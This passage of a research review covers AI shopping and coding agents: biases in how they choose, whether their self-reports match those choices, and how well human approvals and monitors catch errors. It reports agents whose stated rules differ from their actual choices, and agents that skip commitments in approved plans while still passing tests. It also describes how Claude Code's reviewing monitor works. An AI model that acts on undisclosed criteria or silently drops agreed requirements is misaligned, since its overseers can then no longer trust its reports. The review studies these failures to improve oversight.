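None of these models broke a rule, because the prompt told them that the customer had no particular requirements. But the experiment shows the influences that a stated rule would have to overcome. When the researchers told the models to ignore position and put price first, all three became far more sensitive to price and the "Overall Pick" tag lost most of its effect, but position still mattered. Telling the models only to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and it weakened the effect of position in Gemini 2.5 Flash without removing it. Position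 also mattered when the models received a plain text list instead of a web page.

These models date from 2025. The December 2025 revision of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports that agents have improved at simple tasks with one clearly best option but still have strong position biases. A project poster featuring Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro also reports that the effect of position differs between models.

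A restatement would not have mentioned page position, because nobody chose it as a criterion. The user can't infer its effect from a purchase either, since they see each machine in only one place on the page. The effect shows only when someone shuffles the page many times and counts the agent's choices. If the agent added "I'll ignore the order of the products", it would be promising something that none of the three models fully managed when told to.

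### Stated preferences as switches

Models often respond too strongly to a preference the user states. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products in more than 80,000 trials. In one part, six of the models received a short description of the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget." The stated preference then dominated the choice, and the effects of other factors largely disappeared. In a related test, the models responded to a difference in price or rating, but its size mattered surprisingly little.

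A model can misapply a rule that sets an exchange rate between criteria if it interprets the rule too loosely. Suppose a user has said they would pay 10 euros for each percentage point reduction in repair risk, and has lifted the price limit and the certificate requirement. They should get machine C. A model that interprets the rule as "reliability matters" may buy D, which costs 65 euros more than C and lowers the repair risk by only one percentage point.

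When Cherep and colleagues told the models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of endorsements on the page almost disappeared. An explicit instruction had mostly failed to counter the effect of position, so a developer can't tell without testing whether an instruction will work against a particular influence.

The wording of a product page can change which product a model chooses, even when the facts stay the same. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added a sentence to the page for one of two matched products and raised that product's price until a model chose it only half the time. With each of six kinds of added text, the product won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to offset the text ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. For machine B, that would be 8 to 111 euros. One of the largest increases was for a product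 whose page said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, when the rival's page gave the same return rate by saying that 1 out of 10 returns it.

A shop could similarly advertise that 78% of machine A's buyers need no repair within five years, but that wouldn't affect code that reads the 22% repair rate from a table.

### Can a model report its own weights?

It would help if a model that makes choices could accurately describe how it makes them. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could do this.

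1. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators.
2. They gave each character random weights, from −100 to +100, for five attributes such as ceiling height.
3. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
4. The models made new choices for each character, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them.
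5. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

The estimated weights closely matched the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. The reported weights matched the estimated ones less well, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. These were still much higher than the 0.10 and −0.01 for versions of the models that hadn't learned the characters' preferences. Those low correlations are what one would expect if common sense is no help, since Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

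Plunkett and colleagues further trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The correlations also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, for characters the models had never seen and whose preferences they had to imagine. The highest correlation the researchers cite for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

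This is the strongest evidence that a model's restatement can contain information about its choices. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. That may be enough to tell a user that repairs count for more than colour, but it isn't enough to show whether the agent values a point of repair risk at 7 euros or 9, which decides between B and C. The models also reported only on the five attributes in the question, so the test couldn't have detected an influence missing from the list, such as page position.

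### Predicting the next choice

Another way to judge an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees an input, the model's answer and its explanation. The reader then sees a changed input and either infers the model's new answer or says the explanation isn't enough to infer one. A good explanation has generality, which means it lets the reader predict answers to a wide range of inputs, and precision, which means those predictions are right.

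Suppose an agent buys machine A and explains, "I chose a well-reviewed machine at a fair price." This explanation lacks generality because a reader can't tell from it whether the agent will buy B (4.4 stars, 520 euros) or D (4.7 stars, 610 euros) if A sells out. If the agent had said that it buys the cheapest certified machine that has at least 4.3 stars and costs at most 550 euros, the reader would predict B. If the agent then bought D, the explanation would have failed on precision because it led the reader to a wrong prediction.

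A reader might also have guessed B without any explanation. Two successors from 2026 therefore measure predictions before and after the reader sees one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this with both people and language models as readers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as

*ŷ*₁ = *P(x, y, x′)* and *ŷ*₂ = *P(x, y, e, x′)*

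where *P* is the reader, *x* the original input, *y* the model's answer to it, *e* the explanation and *x′* the changed input. The explanation is useful to the extent that *ŷ*₂ matches the model's actual answer more often than *ŷ*₁ does.

A stated rule is easier to test than most explanations because code can apply it in place of a reader. The code can run the rule on thousands of altered catalogues and compare the results with the agent's picks.

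### From an approved plan to finished code

Software developers already approve an agent's plans before it acts, so researchers can check the finished code against those plans. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports such a check with 16 developers, who each planned one new feature with the built-in plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and another with Waypoint. Waypoint presents the plan as a document with marked assumptions and decisions, and a list of checks at the end of each phase.

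The developers made 137 requests and comments while reviewing the plans, and 111 of them were visible in the plans they accepted. Another 14 led to an explanation but no change, 10 were about running the session, and the agents left out only two.

Agents then carried out all 32 plans with nobody watching. Felder and colleagues could trace 51 of the developers' requests from the accepted plan to the result, and the agents had followed 42 of them.

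| Planning tool | Commitments traced | Followed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 33 | 31 | 94% |
| Built-in plan mode | 18 | 11 | 61% |

Getting a correction into the plan was easier than getting the agent to follow it. One of the ten practitioners interviewed beforehand had seen an agent explain requirements correctly and then omit them. Ordinary tests didn't catch these failures. Every finished feature passed all of the researchers' tests, even one for which the agent had built only the server side and not the planned web and mobile parts.

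The difference between the tools is harder to interpret. Six of the seven missed commitments in the built-in mode concerned tests, final checks or working in small steps, and the two sets of commitments differed in size and content. Waypoint also changed several things at once. It plausibly did better because it made the agent go through the criteria one by one and attach evidence, such as the output of a test. A shopping agent could similarly fill in a short form before it pays, with the chosen machine's repair rate, the source of that figure and the address on the factory's certificate.

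### Measuring the gap

A developer can measure how far an agent's choices depart from the stated rule without looking inside the model.

1. Build several hundred sets of products from real listings. Vary the attributes in the rule, and independently vary things that should make no difference, such as position, badges and wording.
2. Give the agent the approved rule and record what it picks from each set.
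3. Apply the rule in code to the same sets and count the disagreements.
4. Fit a statistical model to the agent's picks and compare its weights with the stated ones.

Step 3 gives the most useful single number, the share of choices that the stated rule fails to predict. If the agent departs from the rule in 40 of 500 sets, that share is 8%, give or take about 2.4 percentage points. No departures in 300 sets would suggest a true rate below about 1%. However, if one machine in every set is far better than the rest, an agent whose weights differ from the ones it showed will still make the choices the rule predicts. The developer should therefore include sets in which the best machines are nearly equal, and report those results separately.

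Step 4 explains the disagreements. The usual tool is the conditional logit model, which *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* also used. The probability of picking product *j* from a set is

*P(j)* = exp(*vⱼ*) / Σ exp(*vₖ*), with *vⱼ* = Σ *βᵢ xᵢⱼ*

Here *xᵢⱼ* is the value of attribute *i* for product *j*, the *βᵢ* are the fitted weights, and the sum in the first formula runs over all products in the set. Dividing a weight by the weight on price converts it into euros.

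Suppose the agent has said that it values a point of repair risk at 10 euros, with no hard limits. The fitted weights are −0.02 per euro of price, −0.10 per point of repair risk, +0.60 for the top row and +0.90 for an "Overall Pick" badge.

| Factor | Stated value (euros) | Fitted value (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| One point less repair risk | 10 | 5 |
| Top row of the page | 0 | 30 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 0 | 45 |

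When all four machines are in the same row and none has a badge, C is the right choice under the stated rule, but the fitted model predicts a 44% chance that the agent chooses A and only a 22% chance that it chooses C. If the shop moves C to the top row and gives it the badge, the chance that the agent chooses C rises to 56%. Someone who tested the agent once on that page would probably conclude that it was following the rule.

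One fitted set of weights may not describe a model well. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, examined models' estimates of what a person would pay for things. If the estimates were consistent, the gap between the amounts for two items would equal the payment that made the person indifferent to swapping them. The results suggest that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the estimates. The study covered numerical judgements rather than choices, but a weighted sum would also be a poor description of a preference that acts as a switch. The developer should therefore check how well the fitted weights predict choices that weren't used to fit them. The count in step 3 doesn't need fitted weights.

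The measurement also goes out of date. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, a slight bias against the top row became a clear preference for it. A user's approval of a rule might cover a year of purchases, during which the model that applies the rule could change several times.

### What code can enforce

A final check in code can prevent many of these failures. The model can propose a machine, and code can block the order if the price is over 550 euros or the repair rate is over 10%, much as a merchant checks a cart against an AP2 mandate. This is safer than relying on the model to apply limits written in its instructions. Policy cards, for example, reduced unauthorised purchases but didn't end them, because the models still had to apply the cards.

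However, limits only rule machines out. B and C both meet every limit in the approved rule, under which the agent should then choose the cheaper one, B. If the model picks C because it is in the top row, code that checks only the limits will still accept the order. The developer can prevent this by having code rank the machines too.

Code also depends on the facts it receives. If a model fills in the table, it may copy the repair rate of a different machine from the same brand, and the code will accept the wrong figure. The model may also decide which machines go in the table. If it opens only the first few search results, a machine's position in those results affects the purchase before the code applies any rule. The developer can require the model to give a source for each figure and have code collect the full list of products.

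Some criteria don't fit into a table. Of the 210 checks in Waypoint's plans, 49 needed human judgement, and the agents left those open. If a user wants a washing machine that "feels solid", a model has to score each machine from its reviews. Code can then rank the machines by score, but the wording of the reviews can still affect the scores.

Leaving the model some freedom can also help. The approved rule doesn't mention safety recalls, so code would order machine B even the day after its maker recalled it. A model that reads the product page might notice the recall, and departing from the rule would then be closer to what the user meant. The developer can keep this benefit by allowing the model to stop an order and contact the user, but not to substitute another machine.

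## How much confirmation users accept

When an agent stops an order to check with the user, the check works only if the user reads the message. Users may ask for more checks than they are willing to read, and they may resent a check that would have saved them time. It therefore takes separate evidence to show what users say they want, what they do when an agent asks, and what helps them.

### What people say they want

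*Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which the consultancy Accenture asked 25,590 consumers in 16 countries how much of their shopping they would hand over to an AI agent.

| What the agent would do | Share of people open to it |
|---|---|
| Carry out a set task, such as reordering a product or returning shoes | 74% |
| Choose what to buy within limits, with the person approving before payment | 32% |
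| Choose and pay within limits, without asking | 9% |

The biggest drop is between the first two rows, even though people in the second row still approve the payment. Many people seem reluctant to give up the choice itself, even when they keep a final "yes" or "no". This supports checking the criteria as well as the purchase.

The share of people open to fully automatic buying ranged from 7.0% to 12.5% across five types of purchase, and was highest for recurring services such as insurance and utilities. One person in Hong Kong would let an agent buy detergent because "it's routine and boring", but wanted to choose a hotel room themselves.

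These answers depend heavily on the question asked. In the same survey, 74% said they would rather rely on a personal AI agent than on their best friend to buy something for them, which is hard to reconcile with the 9%. Accenture also has a commercial interest, since it advises retailers on AI.

Most respondents were probably also imagining an agent rather than describing one they had used. Chain Store Age reports two surveys by the logistics company Radial, in which 58% of consumers were open to ordering through an AI assistant but only 6% had done it. More than half (53%) would require approval before any purchase, but few respondents can have had experience repeatedly approving an agent's orders.

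### Approving by habit

Coding agents have been asking software developers for permission for some time. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask before it changed a file or ran a command. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. With the washing-machine figures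 from the expected-value test, a check isn't worthwhile if the user catches fewer than about 5.6% of mistakes.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most developers. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly will reach the fiftieth sooner, which could account for part of the decline. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing the prompts. Even so, 13.6% is so low that these problems would have to have distorted the result a great deal for the prompts to be effective.

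Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 programmers as they repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects, 11,429 reviews in all. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by humans in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

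Yu and colleagues take the drop in comments as a sign that reviewers were inspecting the code less closely. They may be right, but reviewers often comment to point out problems, so better code would also draw fewer comments. The researchers didn't measure the code's quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out real improvement. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence that people miss things, since this study shows only that reviewers' behaviour changed.

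Hospitals have dealt with this problem for longer, because their software warns staff about drug interactions and overdue tests. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, separate two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is overload, when staff have too much work and too many alerts to sort through. The other is desensitisation, when they have seen the same alert many times. A shopping agent could cause either. Sending fewer messages should help with overload, but users can still stop noticing even a monthly message if its content never changes.

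The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of nurses in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study compared different nurses at one point in time and relied partly on their own reports, so it can't establish that the alerts caused the difference. Nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients.

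An agent that learns from approvals should not assume that the user reviewed each request. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. If an agent treats 20 quick approvals as evidence of trust, it will start asking less about purchases the user has stopped examining.

Some experienced users keep supervising their agents. Anthropic's usage figures, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), show that as users gain experience, they use automatic approval more but also interrupt more often. New users interrupt Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. They seem to move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. A shopper who has left an agent to wait for a lower price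 isn't watching, so the agent has to decide when to ask for confirmation.

### What Anthropic did about the prompts

Anthropic introduced an alternative called auto mode in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and in August began making it the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In auto mode, a separate model reviews risky actions in the user's place. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. If the reviewing model blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

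Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that exceeded what users wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, hasn't necessarily agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history.

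Shopping agents could use a similar reviewer to catch a suspicious seller or a price over the limit. It would help much less with the meaning of "reliable", because Machine A comes from an ordinary shop at an ordinary price and nothing about the order looks dangerous. The reviewer helps with criteria only indirectly, since a user who no longer has to approve routine actions has more attention left for the rule.

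### Prompts that hide the consequences

People also approve things because the prompt gives them too little information to object. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as an erased drive. The rest described attacks that would work or weaknesses that hadn't yet led to demonstrated harm.

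The way users reviewed the agent's actions was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may ask whether the agent can run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but a user who agrees is also approving whatever the script contains. "Order machine A for 430 euros?" is uninformative too, because it doesn't mention star ratings or repairs.

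These counts don't measure how risky automatic approval is, because nobody files a report when it works. The model's errors contributed to 168 reports and failures in the software that runs the agent contributed to 218, so users weren't the main problem.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues responded by building YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user reviews them together at the end. It asks beforehand only about sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because the user can't undo a read. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before, about 99% of the time, and needed less input from the user.

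An online shop's basket is already a temporary area of this kind. An agent can search, compare and fill the basket without asking, and the user can review it before paying. But a basket that lists only a model name and a price doesn't show the rule, and neither does an AP2 mandate.

Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, which suggests that the content of a message matters a good deal. The gap shows that the people who click through commands will object to a description of what the agent intends to do. It doesn't measure attention directly, because the agent may well have got more plans wrong than commands, and rejecting a plan can be a way of asking for a small change.

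*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval prompt designs and finds that the most common prompt shows a raw command on a single line, while the most informative displays accompany file edits and plans. When an agent restates the user's criteria and names the measure of reliability it will use, the restatement is closer to a plan than to a raw command.

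### When a check saves time

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied where to place checks in a long task so that the user finishes as quickly as possible. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning trips, filling shopping carts and editing images. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When an agent made a mistake, people usually went through four stages.

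1. Confirm: they compared the result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnose: if it was wrong, they went back to the beginning and looked for the first mistake.
3. Correct: they told the agent how to fix it.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated the work from that point.

Frequent checks add to the time people spend confirming, while rare ones lengthen the search for the mistake and the wait for the agent to redo its work. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is then

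*T(i, j)* = *C* + *q* *V(j)* + Σ *qₘ* [*D* + *F* + *R* + *V(m − 1)*]

*C* is the time the user needs to confirm step *j*, and *q* is the probability that the agent has made no mistake since step *i*. *V(j)* is the shortest expected time to finish after step *j* is verified. The sum covers every step *m* that could be the first mistake, and *qₘ* is the probability that it is. *D* is the time to find that mistake, *F* the time to explain the correction, and *R* the time to redo steps *m* to *j*. A program works backwards from the last step and chooses the check with the lowest *T* at each point.

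Zhou and colleagues tested this on a shopping task, which they modeled as eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of being done correctly and taking 20 seconds to redo. An agent with that accuracy gets all eight steps right only 34% of the time. If it gets the first step wrong, redoing the work takes 160 seconds when the user checks after the eighth step, but 80 seconds when the user checks after the fourth.

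The model rests on four assumptions: results are clearly right or wrong; the user doesn't know the task well and so has to review it from the start; a mistake affects the steps that follow; and once the user has verified a step, all the earlier ones are correct too. The formula also depends on users noticing when a result they check is wrong, which seems unlikely given the experiments on permission prompts.

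In the main study, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. The extra checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. Most of this reduction came from tasks where the agent made a mistake early, which people finished about 29% faster. When the mistake came in the middle, the extra checks made almost no difference, and when it came late, they made people slightly slower.

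Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted the task. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because people only had to think about the most recent steps. But six of each person's seven tasks contained a planted mistake. With a more accurate agent, people would more often have stopped to check work that was already correct, and might have liked the checks less.

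These checks were on execution, such as whether the agent had replaced an out-of-stock item, but the result about timing carries over well to criteria. An agent that decides to judge reliability by star ratings makes its mistake before it opens any product page, and everything it does afterwards depends on that decision. By this reasoning, the best time to check the agent's criteria is before the search.

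Two of the assumptions don't apply well here. For the criterion "reliable," there is no clear line between right and wrong. Zhou and colleagues had the same problem with hotels, where participants in two trials failed to identify an error partly because it wasn't obvious what counted as one. For example, an agent might choose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. A good result also doesn't show that the steps behind it were correct, since an agent can pick machine B by using the wrong rule.

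### One approval for many purchases

If people tire of repeated questions, an agent could let them answer once and apply the answer to later cases. Yan's simulated-day experiment tested a version of this with an agent that handled email, travel, spending and private data. One group approved each of the agent's 18 actions. In a second group, a model let the harmless actions through and users decided on the rest. A third group set standing rules in advance.

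| | Approve each action | Model screens first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent (seconds) | 142 | 120 | 129 |

People with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who had to approve every action, though this difference could be due to chance once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The people with rules also had fewer prompts to answer, but their saving in total time wasn't statistically significant after Yan included the time they spent writing the rules.

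The rules did little because most were "ask", and people then approved the agent's requests more readily. Of the people with standing rules who were asked about an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass, 61% let the agent buy it, compared with 32% of those asked to approve each action. Some of that gap exists because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw no prompt. That can't explain all of it, because the table includes those people and the group with standing rules still let more through. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt they had already dealt with the risk. Yan didn't test this, but participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

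Yan later added people to the standing-rules group without random assignment, but the gap was wider, at 25 points, among the participants who had originally been randomly assigned. A more serious limitation is that the study took about 11 minutes and nobody's money was at stake.

The comparison also casts some doubt on the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. The second group saw eight fewer prompts than the first and did no better at blocking unrequested actions. Habituation may take more than 18 prompts to set in, as Anthropic's figures suggest. If it doesn't, people can't be expected to examine a question closely just because the agent rarely asks one.

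A standing rule about criteria is most useful when it settles later cases. A rule such as "a repair rate of at most 10%" decides most future washing machines, whereas "ask me about reliability" leaves the user to decide on every one. Yan suggests that before people choose "ask", they should see examples of the cases they would be prompted about. The agent could also notice a pattern in their answers and propose a narrower rule for them to confirm.

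*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested narrower rules with Conleash, a system that reuses an approval only within stated boundaries. Before the study, three of the 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. With Conleash, they granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with standard prompts, and 15 of 16 preferred it. People seem willing to approve something between "this once" and "always" when the software offers it. A shopping agent could offer to apply the repair-rate rule to large appliances up to 550 euros for the next year.

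### Which features change acceptance

People want more checking when the stakes are higher. Zhou and colleagues' participants asked for more checks on elaborate tasks, such as planning a trip, than on adding groceries to a cart. But they sometimes misjudged the risk. They regarded shopping as simple and were frustrated when the agent got it wrong, which it often did. Hardly any of these experiments put participants' own money or files at risk, so it is unclear whether people also read more carefully when more is at stake. An agent should therefore decide when to check based on its actual error rate and the harm a mistake would cause, and explain why when it asks about something that looks trivial.

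Timing has the best experimental support as a way to make checks both useful and welcome, provided the user can recognise the mistake. The evidence on frequency is strong for long runs of similar prompts but weak for the difference between ten and 18. The gap between how often users rejected plans and how often they rejected commands suggests that informativeness matters, but Anthropic didn't show people the same decision in both forms. Using one approval to cover many later acts reduces the number of prompts, but it prevents mistakes only if the approval settles those acts correctly. If the approved rule is wrong, the agent will repeat the mistake each time it applies the rule.

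For the washing machine, this suggests two messages. Before searching, the agent states the measure it will use for reliability and asks about the one thing it had to guess. It then searches and compares without interrupting, and puts its choice in the basket with the repair rate next to the price. The user approves the payment. For detergent, once the user has approved the rule, the agent needs to write only when something happens that the rule didn't cover, such as the usual brand going out of stock. That message should open with what is new, because a user who has seen the same message every month may not read past the first line.

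## What a user's approval proves

If the agent writes that it will judge reliability by star ratings and the user replies "yes", the user may have understood the rule and want it. They may equally have trusted the agent to have thought it through, or been in a hurry. Asking whether they understood won't show which, because they could say "yes" to that without understanding too. Doctors using teach-back don't rely on "Do you understand?" for the same reason.

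Prediction is a better test of whether a user understands a rule. They understand it to the extent that they can say what the agent will accept, reject or choose in cases they haven't seen. If *P(X)* is the machine the user expects the agent to buy from a set *X*, and *S(X)* is the machine the stated rule selects, the user understands the rule when *P(X)* = *S(X)* for nearly every new set.

The agent's original rule was to buy the cheapest machine with at least 4.3 stars, a price of at most 550 euros, and any certificate. After the user approves this rule, the agent could ask them what it would buy if A and B sold out. The right answer is nothing, because C has only 4.2 stars and D is too expensive. A user who answers "C, because it hardly ever breaks down" has approved a rule they didn't understand, and the agent can find that out before it orders anything. An easier question, such as whether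 the agent would buy a machine for 900 euros, wouldn't have revealed the misunderstanding.

A user can pass this test and still dislike the rule. They may correctly predict that the agent will reject C, then object to that rejection once they think about it. They can also pass and still get the wrong machine if the agent then chooses by a different rule.

Confidence and satisfaction are much easier to measure than understanding, since each takes only one survey question, but neither shows that a user understood. Yan's participants felt in control while letting through many actions they hadn't asked for. People can also sincerely state a criterion they don't use. According to *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people named urgency as their main reason for wanting AI help with emails, but urgency didn't predict their choices. One suggested explanation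 is that being short of time sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. A shopper might likewise approve a strict ethical criterion because it sounds respectable, but then choose mostly on price.

### How much a "yes" is worth

We can calculate how much an approval should reassure us without testing anyone's understanding. Suppose 20 of every 100 rules that an agent shows differ from what the user means, and users approve 95% of the faithful rules and 80% of the distorted ones. Users would then approve 76 faithful rules and 16 distorted ones, so 17% of the approved rules would be distorted, compared with 20% of all the rules shown.

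Bayes' rule shows why the improvement is so small. In terms of odds, it is

odds of distortion after approval = odds before × *a_d* / *a_f*

where *a_d* is the share of distorted rules that users approve and *a_f* is the share of faithful ones. Here the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.21. If users approved both kinds equally often, the ratio would be 1 and a "yes" would carry no information, whether they approved 99% of rules or 50%. A developer who reports only that users approve 95% of the agent's rules has therefore said very little about whether the rules are right.

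To make approval good evidence, users have to reject most of the distorted rules. If *d* is the chance of distortion beforehand and *t* is the highest chance we would tolerate afterwards, the requirement is

*a_d* ≤ *a_f* × *t*/(1 − *t*) × (1 − *d*)/*d*

With *d* at 20% and *a_f* at 95%, users would have to reject 58% of distorted rules to bring the chance that an approved rule is distorted down to 10%. They would have to reject 80% to reach 5%, and 96% to reach 1%.

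A "no" is more informative than a "yes". In the example, users reject four faithful rules and four distorted ones, so a rejected rule has an even chance of being distorted. The agent should take objections seriously, including vague ones.

### Reviewing an agent's assumptions

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues looked for ways to help people find mistakes made by Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

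In the first, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts produced a wrong answer. Six times, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it, and only half of those users noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, where residents pay a different price, and only two people noticed. Like the choice of star ratings, this assumption was a plausible guess about something the request had left open.

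The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary with citations, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is tentative. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

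In the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and compared that interface with the original. They reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| | Original interface | New interface | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds taken, when people correctly found an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 |
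| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The new interface seems to have made people faster at finding errors and more confident when they missed one, with little effect on accuracy. These estimates are rough, since the 95% intervals for speed and accuracy include zero and the interval for confidence only just excludes it.

The published averages also imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because people rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two with the original interface.

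All of this review took place after the task. A user who approves criteria beforehand has less to read, but can't see what an assumption will lead to. Three participants disagreed with the agent's assumptions and said they would have changed them if the task had been their own, which is an encouraging sign for earlier checks.

### Plans that look sound

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied users' trust in an agent's plans before it carried them out. The agent ran on the old GPT-3.5 and handled six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking a flight and setting an alarm. Three of its initial plans were sound and three were flawed. The study split 248 participants into four groups: one could edit the plan, one could correct the agent as it worked, one could do both, and one could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right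 result.

The researchers counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. Letting people edit the plans didn't improve calibration, and on the alarm task it made calibration worse. Among the people who couldn't edit, the published figures imply that about 87% trusted the sound plans and about 87% trusted the flawed ones, so their trust didn't indicate which plans were sound.

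Some of that trust was more reasonable than it looks, because a flawed plan can still work. The plan for paying off a credit card led to the right result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone. Trust in the plan for two currency exchanges was more clearly misplaced, because the plan put both exchanges into one step and the agent could do only one thing per step. The agent never succeeded without an edit to the plan, yet 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

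The next table applies the approval formula to these results and to Kaufman and colleagues' test of programmers. It counts trusting a plan, or calling an answer or check correct, as approval.

| People judging | Approved when sound | Approved when flawed | Chance of a flaw after approval, if 20% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on code (Kaufman and colleagues) | 74% | 51% | 15% |
| An agent's answers, new interface (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 100% | 46% | 10% |
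| An agent's plans, no editing (He and colleagues) | 87% | 87% | 20% |

The best result comes from people who had about five minutes for each answer and a browser to check it with. Few shoppers would spend that long checking an agent's restatement of their criteria.

Professionals rely on plans too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. Several assumed that the agent's plan accurately reflected what it had done, and judged the work by the quality of the plan. One looked only at the plan and the result and didn't care "what it does in between". Some also trusted the agent more in areas they knew little about, such as an unfamiliar code library, where they were least able to check its work.

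Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since agents produce more than anyone can read closely. That seems fair to the developers, but it doesn't make the assumption true. Felder and colleagues found that agents skipped commitments in plans developers had accepted. Even if a user understands a rule perfectly, their approval is not evidence that the agent will follow it.

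### Choice blindness

Research on choice blindness casts some doubt on whether people judge a restatement better than they judge a stranger's code or an agent's travel plans, even though the restatement describes their own wishes.

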